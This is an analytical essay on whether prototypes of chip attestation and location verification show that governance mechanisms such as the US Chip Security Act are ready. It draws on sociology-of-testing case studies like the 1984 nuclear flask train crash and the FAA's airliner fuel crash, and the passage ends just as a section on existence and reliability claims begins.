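# Prototypes as Evidence That AI Governance Mechanisms Are Feasible

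## How a chip or server proves something about itself

Technical AI governance uses engineering, alongside law and inspection, to check or limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of its proposals concern AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run large models, because only a few companies make the advanced ones. Such a chip can store a secret key and sign statements with it, which lets someone far away check which chip signed and what software it had loaded. Engineers call this remote attestation, and its ordinary uses have little to do with AI policy. *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the example of a bank whose servers deal only with machines they can confirm are in a good state.

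The nearest use for governments is export control. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would require exported advanced chips to come with some means of detecting illegal diversion. The House committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical means, including on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options in the draft as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. A company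 attestation is a firm's own declaration, not a machine's signature. The bill is not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that House and Senate leaders had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to pass.

An outside evaluator wants to know what a model can do, but the developer wants to keep the model secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip could certify the result of a test. A developer could then show that a model had scored below some threshold on a capability test without handing over the model or a record of its behaviour.

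The same report discusses international limits on training. States in a technological race hesitate to restrict themselves unless they can see that their rivals are doing the same, but full inspection would expose the technology. A chip that kept a trustworthy count of its arithmetic operations could support a narrower claim, for example that training a model took fewer than an agreed number.

In all these cases, one party, usually called the verifier, checks the conduct of another, the prover.

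### Remote attestation step by step

The method relies on digital signatures. A signing device holds a private key, which it must keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid.

During manufacture, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, burns a secret number called the Device Identity Key into fuses on the silicon of each H100, a data-centre chip. Each H100 has its own key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor inside the chip can access it. NVIDIA documents this design only in outline, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the device key, a signed statement that the key belongs to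 a genuine NVIDIA chip. Another certificate confirms the identity of that certificate's signer, and so on up to a root certificate that NVIDIA signs itself.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the provisioning of keys can forge evidence. A manufacturer that generates a key outside the device and copies it in must guard the key along the whole path. The risk is smaller if the device generates its own key and the private part never leaves it, but the factory must still make sure that it certifies the right public key.

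When the machine starts, it measures its software, which means computing a hash of the code. A hash is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the code changes. Birkholz and colleagues describe a simple device with a starting program in read-only memory, a bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system) and the operating system's kernel. The read-only program measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel. Nothing measures the read-only program, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's account of it. The H100 also mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

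The verifier now sends a challenge, *n*, which is an unpredictable random number. Without it, a dishonest owner could record a good reply, change the software, and replay the old reply later. The device returns its list of measurements, *m*, with a signature over both *n* and *m* made with the attestation key. The signature must therefore be newer than the challenge. The measurements may be older, since the device may have taken them at start-up. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device's state can also change right after it signs.

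On the H100, *m* consists of 64 records, each with the hash of some component or setting, and the report also identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. The verifier has several things to establish:

- The signature is valid under the device's public key, and *n* is the number that the verifier sent.
- The certificates lead back to the maker's root. NVIDIA's procedure has the verifier use its own stored copy of the root certificate, so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one.
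- Each measurement matches the maker's records. NVIDIA publishes signed files of expected values for its driver and firmware releases, and a single mismatch is enough for the chip to fail.
- The maker has not withdrawn any certificate.

That last check, revocation, is needed because a thief with a leaked key can make mathematically valid signatures, and the only remedy is to stop accepting them. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that returns the current status of a device certificate, and the verifier queries it for every certificate in the chain. Revocation helps only against compromises the maker knows about. If the flaw is in software that the maker can fix, the device can install the update, and its next report will show the new version.

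A successful check establishes a machine's identity and software state but not its location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes of NVIDIA's scheme. Proposals for locating chips therefore add another method. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, favours timing the signals between a chip and servers at known places.

### Enclaves on processors and on AI chips

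Attestation alone tells the verifier which software started, but on an ordinary server the owner could still read or alter that software's memory while it ran. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that shields code and data even from whoever operates the machine. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, defines it as an environment that prevents outsiders from viewing or altering data in use and from altering the code. Confidential computing means running work inside an enclave that is built into hardware and can attest to its state. The Consortium requires hardware because an attacker who controls a lower layer of a computer can usually get round protections in the layers above.

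The leading versions on general-purpose processors are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, so the server's operating system and administrators can read only scrambled data.

An AI chip is harder to protect because it has to work on unencrypted data and receives that data over a connection that the server's owner can tap. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced commercially with the H100 generation, depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The driver inside that virtual machine sets up secret session keys with the chip and checks the chip's attestation. Data then crosses the connection encrypted, and the chip decrypts it inside a protected region of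 its own memory that the host cannot read. Gu and colleagues tested part of this isolation by reading through the 16 megabytes of address space that expose an H100's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. The team asked NVIDIA to explain what those registers do and why they need to stay readable.

Protection has grown with each generation of chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that traffic between H100s on their fast direct link is unencrypted, a drawback for large models that need many chips at once. At the time, only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in confidential mode in production. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the direct link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check for Blackwell in which a remote party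 examines signed reports from both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA chip, and the chip releases its session keys only after the chain of proof is verified.

Confidential computing reduces the number of parties a user has to trust, but the chip maker remains the most important of them. NVIDIA sets the device keys, signs the certificates, and runs the services that hold the expected measurements, report revocations and, if the user wishes, carry out the verification. Using Intel's attestation service instead does not remove this dependence, because it forwards the evidence from an NVIDIA chip to NVIDIA's verifier and issues no result if that verifier is unavailable.

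The cloud operator should be unable to read the data, but it still has physical control of the machine. It can switch the machine off, and the customer trusts it not to attempt the more elaborate physical attacks that these products do not claim to withstand.

A hash identifies a program exactly, but it doesn't show whether the program is malicious or has bugs. The verifier must also read the code, rely on someone who has read it, or trust whoever wrote it. Much of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so outsiders have to trust its author.

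### When the prover owns the machine

An adversary model is a stated set of assumptions about who will try to defeat a mechanism, and with what access and resources. A security claim is meaningful only relative to an adversary model, because the same chip can be safe against a curious administrator but not against an intelligence service.

In the usual commercial case, a hospital rents cloud computers to analyse patient records. The hospital is the verifier and the cloud company is the prover. Both want the check to work, since the cloud company is selling the assurance that its staff cannot see the records. If the check fails, the hospital does not send its data. The likely attacker is an intruder or a dishonest employee with limited time at the machine and a lot to lose.

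The Consortium's threat model includes the machine's owner among the possible attackers. It covers attacks through software, attacks on the attestation protocol, and simple physical attacks such as plugging a device into a port. It excludes long or invasive physical access, tampering while the chip is being made or given its keys, and attacks that only stop the service. The stated aim is to keep attacks from being "economically or logically viable", though the Consortium adds that nation states may judge viability differently.

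Governance mechanisms tend to fall in the excluded part. The verifier is a regulator or treaty partner, and the prover is often a company or state that has bought the chips and keeps them on its own premises for years. Some provers will want the check to succeed, such as a developer with a clean record that hopes to satisfy a regulator. Others, such as smugglers, gain from a false result, and a state can have its own laboratories try to produce one. Refusal to answer also matters more here, because a hospital that gets no answer can withhold its data, while a regulator has nothing to withhold and needs a rule for what happens when a chip doesn't respond.

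The governance literature treats this as an unsolved problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted actors' control of the chip's surroundings among the severe hardware challenges for on-chip checks, and proposes physical monitoring, such as tamper-evident cameras, as one countermeasure. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip and a second, supervising processor in an enclosure that erases its keys when someone tampers with it, and they want the enclosure to withstand highly motivated states. They are confident that some version is technically feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls NVIDIA's confidential mode on the H100 the most relevant existing product, but still classifies enclaves on AI chips as needing research and development before they can be used for governance. Meanwhile,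 researchers have demonstrated and published ways to defeat the commercial enclaves that such proposals build on.

### Proof of concept, pilot and deployment

A proof of concept, or prototype, is a first working version built to show that something can be done. One example is Graviton, a 2018 research design for an enclave on a graphics chip. The design called for changes to the chip's command processor, but the researchers could not alter NVIDIA's proprietary hardware, so they evaluated the idea by emulation, according to Gu and colleagues.

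A pilot is a limited trial with real parties or real assets. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a service that monitors the chips in a data centre and can verify their integrity by attestation. Before releasing it, NVIDIA gave early access to selected customers, including the cloud firms Lambda and IREN, and drew on their feedback.

Deployment is routine use across the whole population of chips, models or firms that a rule covers. Device keys have reached that stage for the H100, because NVIDIA fuses one into every H100, whoever buys it. Fleet Intelligence has not, although Converge Digest (2026) reported its general release in May 2026. Its integrity check runs daily or on request, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, and NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in software that the customer installs. For the Chip Security Act, the population would be every covered chip exported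 from the United States, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country.

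## The argument from a working prototype to a ready policy

The usual case for making a technical check compulsory is that engineers have built a version that works, so lawmakers can write a rule that relies on it. This readiness argument depends on several further claims that its users seldom state. The debate over the Chip Security Act is a good place to look for them, because supporters and opponents have argued in public about what the existing prototypes prove.

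### What the bill would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the US House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require a location check on every covered chip before export, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". The bill does not define "feasible", and the clause seems to fix the judgement on the day the bill becomes law, before the requirement starts. If so, someone who can show a working prototype on that day has a legal argument for feasibility as well as a rhetorical one.

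Commerce had a year to study further protections, such as ways to stop owners from disabling or manipulating chips, and to estimate what it would cost to defeat those protections at scale. By then the first location requirement could already have been in force for six months.

The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text dated 15 July 2025, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year and added the list of acceptable mechanisms. Two of these, on-site audits and a company's own certification, need no new technology, though certification counts only if the company keeps continuous control of its chips. The technical option was a ping from a landmark server, a server at a known location that times the chip's replies. Under a new clause, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a hardware-based location device.

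The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the tally as 42 to 0. The bill's aim had also changed by then. The committee text that Rehman quotes calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", which is harder to establish than the product's location.

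Huizenga offered a longer version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give Commerce 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to put the requirement into force. If Commerce used all of the first 210 days, it would have 155 left to propose the regulations and bring the requirement into force. It could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. The "feasible and appropriate" clause remained in all these versions.

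By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Eastland reported that he gave it on 3 December 2026, and her sources said the text had changed little. The negotiators had not yet published the final package, so it was unclear which deadlines it would include.

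### The case for readiness

In *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of seven common objections to the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to the objection that the technology isn't feasible by writing, "Working prototypes already exist on Nvidia H100 chips." It adds that engineers have used network delay measurements for decades, that chips already report their temperature and power consumption, and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, and concludes that a feasibility study would be a needless delay.

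The NVIDIA quotation is weaker evidence than the Fund suggests. "Feasible to develop" means that someone could write the software. A company can say that in good faith about a product with no finished code, security review or users.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and he has gone further. While preparing a bill of his own, he told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026 he said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

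This is weak evidence. Foster said that the representatives never put anything in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. It is also unclear how much "this" covered. Audits can satisfy the bill, and NVIDIA says that it already inspects customers' sites after shipment, so an engineer could truthfully say yes to the bill as a whole while having doubts about pings.

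Supporters have interests too. The Fund campaigns for the bill, and Foster wants to introduce a stricter one next year that would require a chip to verify a licence before it could connect. His case for that will be easier to make if everyone agrees that tracking is simple. Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing the Act, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. A tracking mandate would presumably be good for their business.

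### The case against it

In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Their main request, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to lead it.

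The associations' central objection was that prototypes demonstrated in closed, highly controlled settings do not reflect the complexity of large-scale deployment. Nobody had tried the proposed mechanisms at global scale or against adversaries, or established that they were reliable or secure. They also pointed out that many data centres are air-gapped, with little or no internet connection, so a server may be unable to ping the chips inside them.

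Eight months later the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The House draft of July 2025 had already allowed audits and company certifications, so this objection applied to only one way of complying.

The associations' members sell chips and the equipment around them. They would bear the cost of compliance, and they fear losing foreign customers who distrust a product that reports its location. NVIDIA, a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, also disputes that there is much of a problem to solve. In October 2026 it called the known diversion of controlled American products insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). None of this makes the associations wrong about testing,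 because whether anyone had tried to defeat the mechanism is a question of fact.

NVIDIA's public position then shifted. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that NVIDIA planned to require neoclouds outside the United States to run its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, from 30 November. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. By NVIDIA's count, the service already monitored more than 100,000 chips, and the company now describes it as a tool to verify location and identity for export compliance. The announcement came three days before senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive about export controls, when Congress was close to imposing a mandate anyway.

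So a large supplier has a tool that it is willing to impose on some customers. That is real evidence about installation but much weaker evidence about smugglers, because the customer installs the software and NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will apply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

### How a prototype becomes a rating

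Policy researchers make the same inference less explicitly when they turn a demonstration into a rating, a price or a date. In August 2026 IAPS called delay-based location, which infers location from the timing of pings, "novel" but rated its effectiveness "high". Both could be true, but a high rating for a new method is a forecast, and a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether the method is expected to work on smugglers or only on honest customers.

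The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a report in 2025 that gives feasibility grades and timelines for verification mechanisms. The timelines are more useful than the grades because anyone can later check whether they were right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which RAND published the same year, is more cautious. It describes several layers of verification but adds that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, a caveat that summary tables tend to omit.

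Transformer's article moves quickly from reporting that researchers demonstrated delay-based location on H100s to giving IAPS researchers' estimates for implementation. They estimate that the firmware update would cost less than a million dollars to roll out and that the whole implementation could take as little as six months. They also estimate that it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The article suggests that the real cost could be lower because the H100 demonstration ran on Google's existing cloud servers.

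These sums are small beside a trade worth billions, and they may well be right, but they cover only the rollout, not the cost of keeping the system working once smugglers had a reason to attack it. Six months is also the optimistic end of the range, and it matches the 180 days in the original bill almost exactly, which would have left the regulator no time to write a rule first.

Some critics make the opposite mistake with dates. Transformer reports the objection that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two or three years. That would matter if the bill required new hardware, but James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told the magazine that the chips already contain the necessary key, and the later drafts rule out any mandate for physical changes. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

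Cost comparisons between ways of complying have the same limits. Infobae, again relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest option in the bill. That is a good reason to prefer pings if they work.

### The argument in five premises

Let X stand for what the mechanism does. For chip location, X is roughly that a chip signs and returns a reply fast enough to show that it lies within a certain distance of a known server. The readiness argument then goes:

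1. In a test, the system did X.
2. X is what the policy needs.
3. The system would do X across the whole population of chips, models or firms that the rule covers.
4. It would do X when the owner tries to make it fail.
5. The bodies named in the rule can install and run it by the date set.

Therefore, lawmakers can adopt the rule now.

A prototype directly supports premise 1, which is a claim that something happened at least once under stated conditions. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about reliability under conditions the test may not have included, and premises 2 and 5 are mostly about law and institutions.

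All five premises have to hold. Suppose someone is certain of premise 1 and 90% confident in each of the other four. If those four were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. They probably aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a person can find every premise plausible and still have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong about the conclusion.

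A prototype that verifies a chip's location nearly met the needs of the original bill, which required location verification. Later versions focused on illegal diversion, and the June 2026 amendment would have Commerce look for mechanisms that can show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". Measuring distance cannot show who is using a chip, which can sit in an approved data centre in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The amendment's binding requirement covers only diversion, which a ping can address. Even then, Infobae notes, the bill would let the authorities learn where a diverted chip was but not switch it off.

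A prototype can help with this premise because its builders have to say exactly what X is, and people can then compare that definition with the wording of the law.

The prototypes that the Fund cites run on H100s, but the bill covers data-centre products in several export-control categories, from any company, including models not yet designed. The H100 result carries over best to machines like those in the test, with the same kind of device key and a good network connection, and worst to the air-gapped sites that the trade associations described.

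The Fund's attempt to address worries about surveillance makes it harder to see how pings would work against an unwilling owner. To reassure people that pings would create no secret access to a chip, the Fund explains that the software would be "controlled by the chip's owner". It also says that companies would run the whole verification process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This is a sensible response to concerns about surveillance, but a poor one to concerns about smuggling, because the owner may be the person under suspicion.

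The Fund could reply that when an owner disables the software, the missing signal is itself informative. That is fair if someone acts on it. The June amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed in place, but only after a reasonable time for repairs. At first, a stolen chip would look the same as one with a broken connection.

**Can the named bodies run it in time?** Someone has to operate the landmark servers, investigate chips that don't answer, and decide when a failure becomes a violation. Much of this work would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, and Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November supports this premise, at least for NVIDIA's customers. A prototype provides little evidence about it, since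 researchers can run a demonstration without hiring inspectors.

### Two ways to skip steps

The Fund's closing summary clearly slides from premise 1 to the conclusion. It says "The technology exists, industry concedes feasibility", then presents the choice as one between implementing verification and letting American technology strengthen adversaries. This reasoning rests almost entirely on the H100 prototypes and NVIDIA's remark. Elsewhere the Fund points to audits and certifications for air-gapped sites, which partly addresses the whole population, but it gives no argument that the ping would survive an owner who attacks it. It also accuses the trade associations of creating a Catch-22 by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it.

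The Semiconductor Industry Association reasons in the reverse direction, from "new" and "untested" to potentially "infeasible." But a lack of evidence doesn't show what engineers can do, and an untested mechanism may work. The word "potentially" keeps the sentence defensible, because almost anything untested is potentially infeasible, but a hurried reader will think somebody has found a reason the mechanism cannot work. Infobae's headline turned the phrase into a denial by the industry. The trade associations had been more careful in their 2025 letter, where they mostly asked for tests that nobody had done.

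Both sides also tend to treat the bill as if it depended on pings. Commerce could implement the Act without any H100 prototype by choosing audits for every exporter. Supporters can cite audits to answer the objection about air-gapped data centres, but then the prototype is no longer evidence that the bill as a whole is feasible. Opponents who show that pings aren't ready have shown only that Commerce should start with another method.

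The argument for audits would need its own version of the five premises. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move the evidence or borrow chips. Inspectors have long been able to count machines in a building, so premise 1 is easy to establish here, and premise 4 is again the hard one.

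### A demonstration read from Beijing

American supporters of the bill cite the existence of working location checks as a reason to pass it, but China's internet regulator has used the claim that tracking technology exists as a reason to distrust an American chip. In July 2025 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the security of its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American AI experts on chip tracking as part of its case.

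NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. The House drafters had already written that the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch, and timing a ping doesn't need one. This may not reassure a foreign government, which can't easily confirm what a chip's closed firmware can do. Transformer's reading is that backdoors and tracking are the same commercial problem for NVIDIA, because overseas customers who stop trusting its chips may buy fewer of them.

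## What an experiment, a demonstration and a test can each show

People in the dispute over the Chip Security Act disagree about what kind of evidence the H100 location prototypes provide, though hardly anyone denies that the prototypes worked. The word "demonstrated" obscures this disagreement because people use it for experiments, demonstrations and tests.

An experiment is a trial whose outcome is uncertain even to the people running it. A demonstration is a prepared display of something its makers already know. They have usually rehearsed it, and if it fails they tend to blame the presentation rather than what they were presenting. A test simulates later use so that engineers can predict how a device will behave in service. The same event can be all three to different people, so the organisers' name for it is not a reliable guide.

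Sociologists of science have studied these differences for decades, mostly with examples far from computing. Harry Collins's paper *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988) centers on two staged crashes from 1984. He and fellow sociologist Trevor Pinch later returned to both crashes in *The Golem at Large* and judged that the conclusions people drew from them about safety were less clear than they appeared.

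### The train and the flask

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board sent spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks, which many people thought was dangerous. The Board tried scale models, then dropped a full-size flask from 29.5 feet, but the public still wasn't convinced the flasks were safe, a museum curator told Learn in *Britain Deliberately Crashed a Train Into a Nuclear Flask at 100 MPH*.

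On 17 July 1984 the Board crashed a train into a flask that lay across the rails on an overturned wagon. The driverless locomotive and its three coaches, 239 tons in all, ran for eight miles along a test track in Leicestershire and hit the flask at about 100 miles an hour. Some 1,500 guests watched, and millions more saw it on television. The crash wrecked the locomotive, but the flask barely leaked. It had held 100 pounds of pressure and lost 0.29 pounds according to Garside, in *Operation Smash Hit!*, or 0.26 according to Learn.

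Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, told the cameras that people who doubted this were "not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, interpret this as a claim that the crash had shown the flasks were safe.

Collins starts from the fact that the Board's engineers had already dropped, crushed and burned flasks, and had good reason to expect this one to survive. IFLScience's *On July 17, 1984, Millions of People Tuned In* similarly says the crash taught little that more conventional tests could not have. For the engineers, the crash was therefore a demonstration, or what Collins calls a display of virtuosity, a performance that shows off the performers' command of their materials. The audience took it for an experiment, an event that could have gone either way, and this gave it much of its power to persuade.

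Viewers could see that the flask survived this crash, but very few knew enough about flask designs, angles of impact and fires to judge whether the crash fairly represented the accidents that might happen on a working railway. Marshall said that the public had been tired of taking the experts' word, yet after the crash they still had to rely on experts to know which accidents to worry about.

The Board tried to make the crash severe. Garside, drawing on the Board's own booklet, writes that the flask lay at the worst-case angle and that the locomotive was the heaviest British Rail had. But the people who worked out the worst case also wanted the flask to pass. Greenpeace and other critics argued that different accidents could be harsher. For example, a flask thrown against a bridge support may not be able to move on impact, as a flask on open track can when a train hits it.

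Some of the parts were also stand-ins. Amusing Planet's *The Nuclear Flask Train Crash Test* (2024) reports that three tons of steel bars replaced the fuel rods. The flask had already been through the earlier drop, which makes its survival more impressive, but the engineers had given it a new lid, and the lid is presumably where such a flask is most likely to leak. None of this suggests cheating, but the crash supported a narrower claim than the one Marshall made.

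### The airliner and the fuel

In a plane crash, fuel from a torn tank can spread as a fine mist that catches fire easily. In the early 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing a polymer additive to stop the mist from forming. The additive had done well in simulated impacts. In December 1984 the FAA and NASA filled an old Boeing 720 with the treated fuel, flew it by remote control and crashed it in the California desert. They called this the Controlled Impact Demonstration.

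They had spent more than four years preparing, with 14 flights and about 69 practice approaches. The plane was meant to land on the centreline with its wings level and its engines idling, and eight posts would then slice open the wings and leave the cabin intact. Instead it came down left wing first, at full throttle and pointing off to one side. A post cut through an engine and then through the cabin, and burning fuel got inside. The fire took more than an hour to put out, and investigators estimated that about a quarter of the passengers on a full plane could have survived.

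The failure turned the demonstration back into an experiment, because people had to work out what had happened. Perhaps the fuel didn't work, or perhaps it worked but could not cope with an engine cut open at full power. Some observers thought the additive had made the first fire less intense. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Antimisting-fuel research and development for commercial aircraft* still described the goal as achievable with more development and reported no insurmountable technical problems.

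It is hard to prove that blaming the landing was an excuse, though it may look like one. Collins and Pinch call this difficulty the experimenter's regress. Nobody can be sure that a test was done properly without knowing the correct result, which is what the test was meant to find out. Nobody could tell from the crash alone whether the fuel or the landing was at fault, so people would blame whichever one fit their existing view of the fuel.

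The botched landing made the event a poor demonstration but arguably a better test, since real airliners in trouble don't come down wings level on the centreline with the engines idling. The conditions of the flask crash got less scrutiny, at least from its organisers, because the flask passed. When a system fails, its builders search the test conditions for an excuse. They have little reason to examine those conditions after a success, so somebody else has to.

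### Does the test resemble the use?

Pinch turned this into a general account in his 1993 essay *Toward a Sociology of Testing*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People test a technology because they want to know how it will behave in use.
2. To get from the test to the use, they have to assume that the two are alike in the ways that matter.
3. No two events are alike in every way, so somebody has to judge which ways matter.
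4. The test result can't make that judgement, because the result is the same whichever way the judgement goes.

So people can agree about what the instruments recorded and still disagree about whether the technology works. Premises 3 and 4 of the readiness argument are both judgements of this kind. Premise 3 extends the test result to the whole population of chips, and premise 4 extends it to an owner who wants the mechanism to fail.

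Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, describes a dispute over whether test flights showed how accurate the missiles would be in a war. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that slight differences in gravity along the untested route, among other things, could push every warhead off target in the same direction. Repeated shots at Kwajalein would not reveal such an error, however tightly they clustered. Defenders replied that the military had mapped the Earth's gravity and that the guidance systems corrected for it.

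That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the gravity maps, whose measurements and assumptions a determined critic can also question. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) discusses a passage in which MacKenzie asks whether enough investigation eventually reaches technical facts that nobody could rationally dispute. His answer is roughly that it doesn't. People stop investigating at some point, and where they stop depends partly on whom they trust and what they want. For example, some of the doubters preferred bombers to missiles.

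MacKenzie also found that the people most confident in the accuracy figures were those committed to the missiles but not involved in measuring them. The people who produced the figures knew how many judgements had gone into them, and opponents of the programme distrusted them. Collins says more simply in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that the further people are from the work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them. Legislators who learn about a prototype from a briefing are probably in MacKenzie's most confident group.

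A clear example of a test is the one a new jet engine must pass for bird strikes, which the sociologist John Downer describes in *Epistemological Chicken*. Engineers fire a dead four-pound bird into a running engine, though very large engines are now tested with an eight-pound bird. They also fire a volley of eight birds weighing a pound and a half each and another of sixteen three-ounce birds. The engine fails if it breaks apart, catches fire, can't be shut down afterwards, or throws blade fragments through its housing.

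These criteria are strict, but the test only approximates real flight, where engines meet gulls, ducks and geese in varying numbers. Engineers can't test every combination, so they fix a few features and ignore the rest. The regulator specifies the bird's weight but not its species, as Downer explains in an article for Cabinet (2009), so a chicken can stand in for a gull. That is sensible if the damage depends mostly on weight. Engineers believe it does because of earlier tests and accidents, but to interpret those they also had to decide which features mattered.

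Making a bird-strike test for jet engines more uniform can make it less realistic. An artificial bird of standard size and density gives every manufacturer the same challenge, but it is less like a goose than a real chicken is. A test with a real chicken, though, strictly shows only how an engine handles that particular chicken.

### Does this prove too much?

Every test differs from use in some way. If that were enough to dismiss a test, nobody could certify an engine or open a bridge, and opponents could keep rejecting any governance mechanism by pointing to another difference. Collins and Pinch don't want readers to dismiss tests this way. They say they are not advising readers to worry more about boarding a plane, and that nobody seriously disputes whether barrels, cars or personal computers work. They also admit that their cases are unrepresentative, because they picked only disputes.

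The best reply is that people can name some differences in advance, say how each would change the result, and check. The bird-strike test for engines is a small example. The regulator saw that the old test might be too easy for very large engines, so it raised the weight of the bird.

The trade associations' letter about chip tracking contains both kinds of objection. The point about air-gapped data centres concerns a specific difference between prototype and deployment, and it is clear how an air gap would stop a ping. The point about the complexity of large-scale deployment applies to every prototype, so it is useful only if someone specifies which complexity would cause problems.

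This reply leaves out the differences that nobody has thought of, which Downer argues cause many of the failures that matter. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models alone can't establish the near-perfect reliability that people expect of jetliners. He attributes much of the high reliability that jetliners do achieve to their slowly changing designs, which let engineers learn from decades of service and rare accidents. Evidence about AI chips has less time to build up, because NVIDIA had already moved on from the H100 while people were still arguing about the prototypes that ran on it. Also, unlike a bird that flies into an engine, a smuggler can study a location check and look for conditions that its builders missed.

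### Existence claims and reliability claims

An existence claim is a claim that a system did X at least once under stated conditions. One well-documented instance proves it, and later failures do not disprove it.

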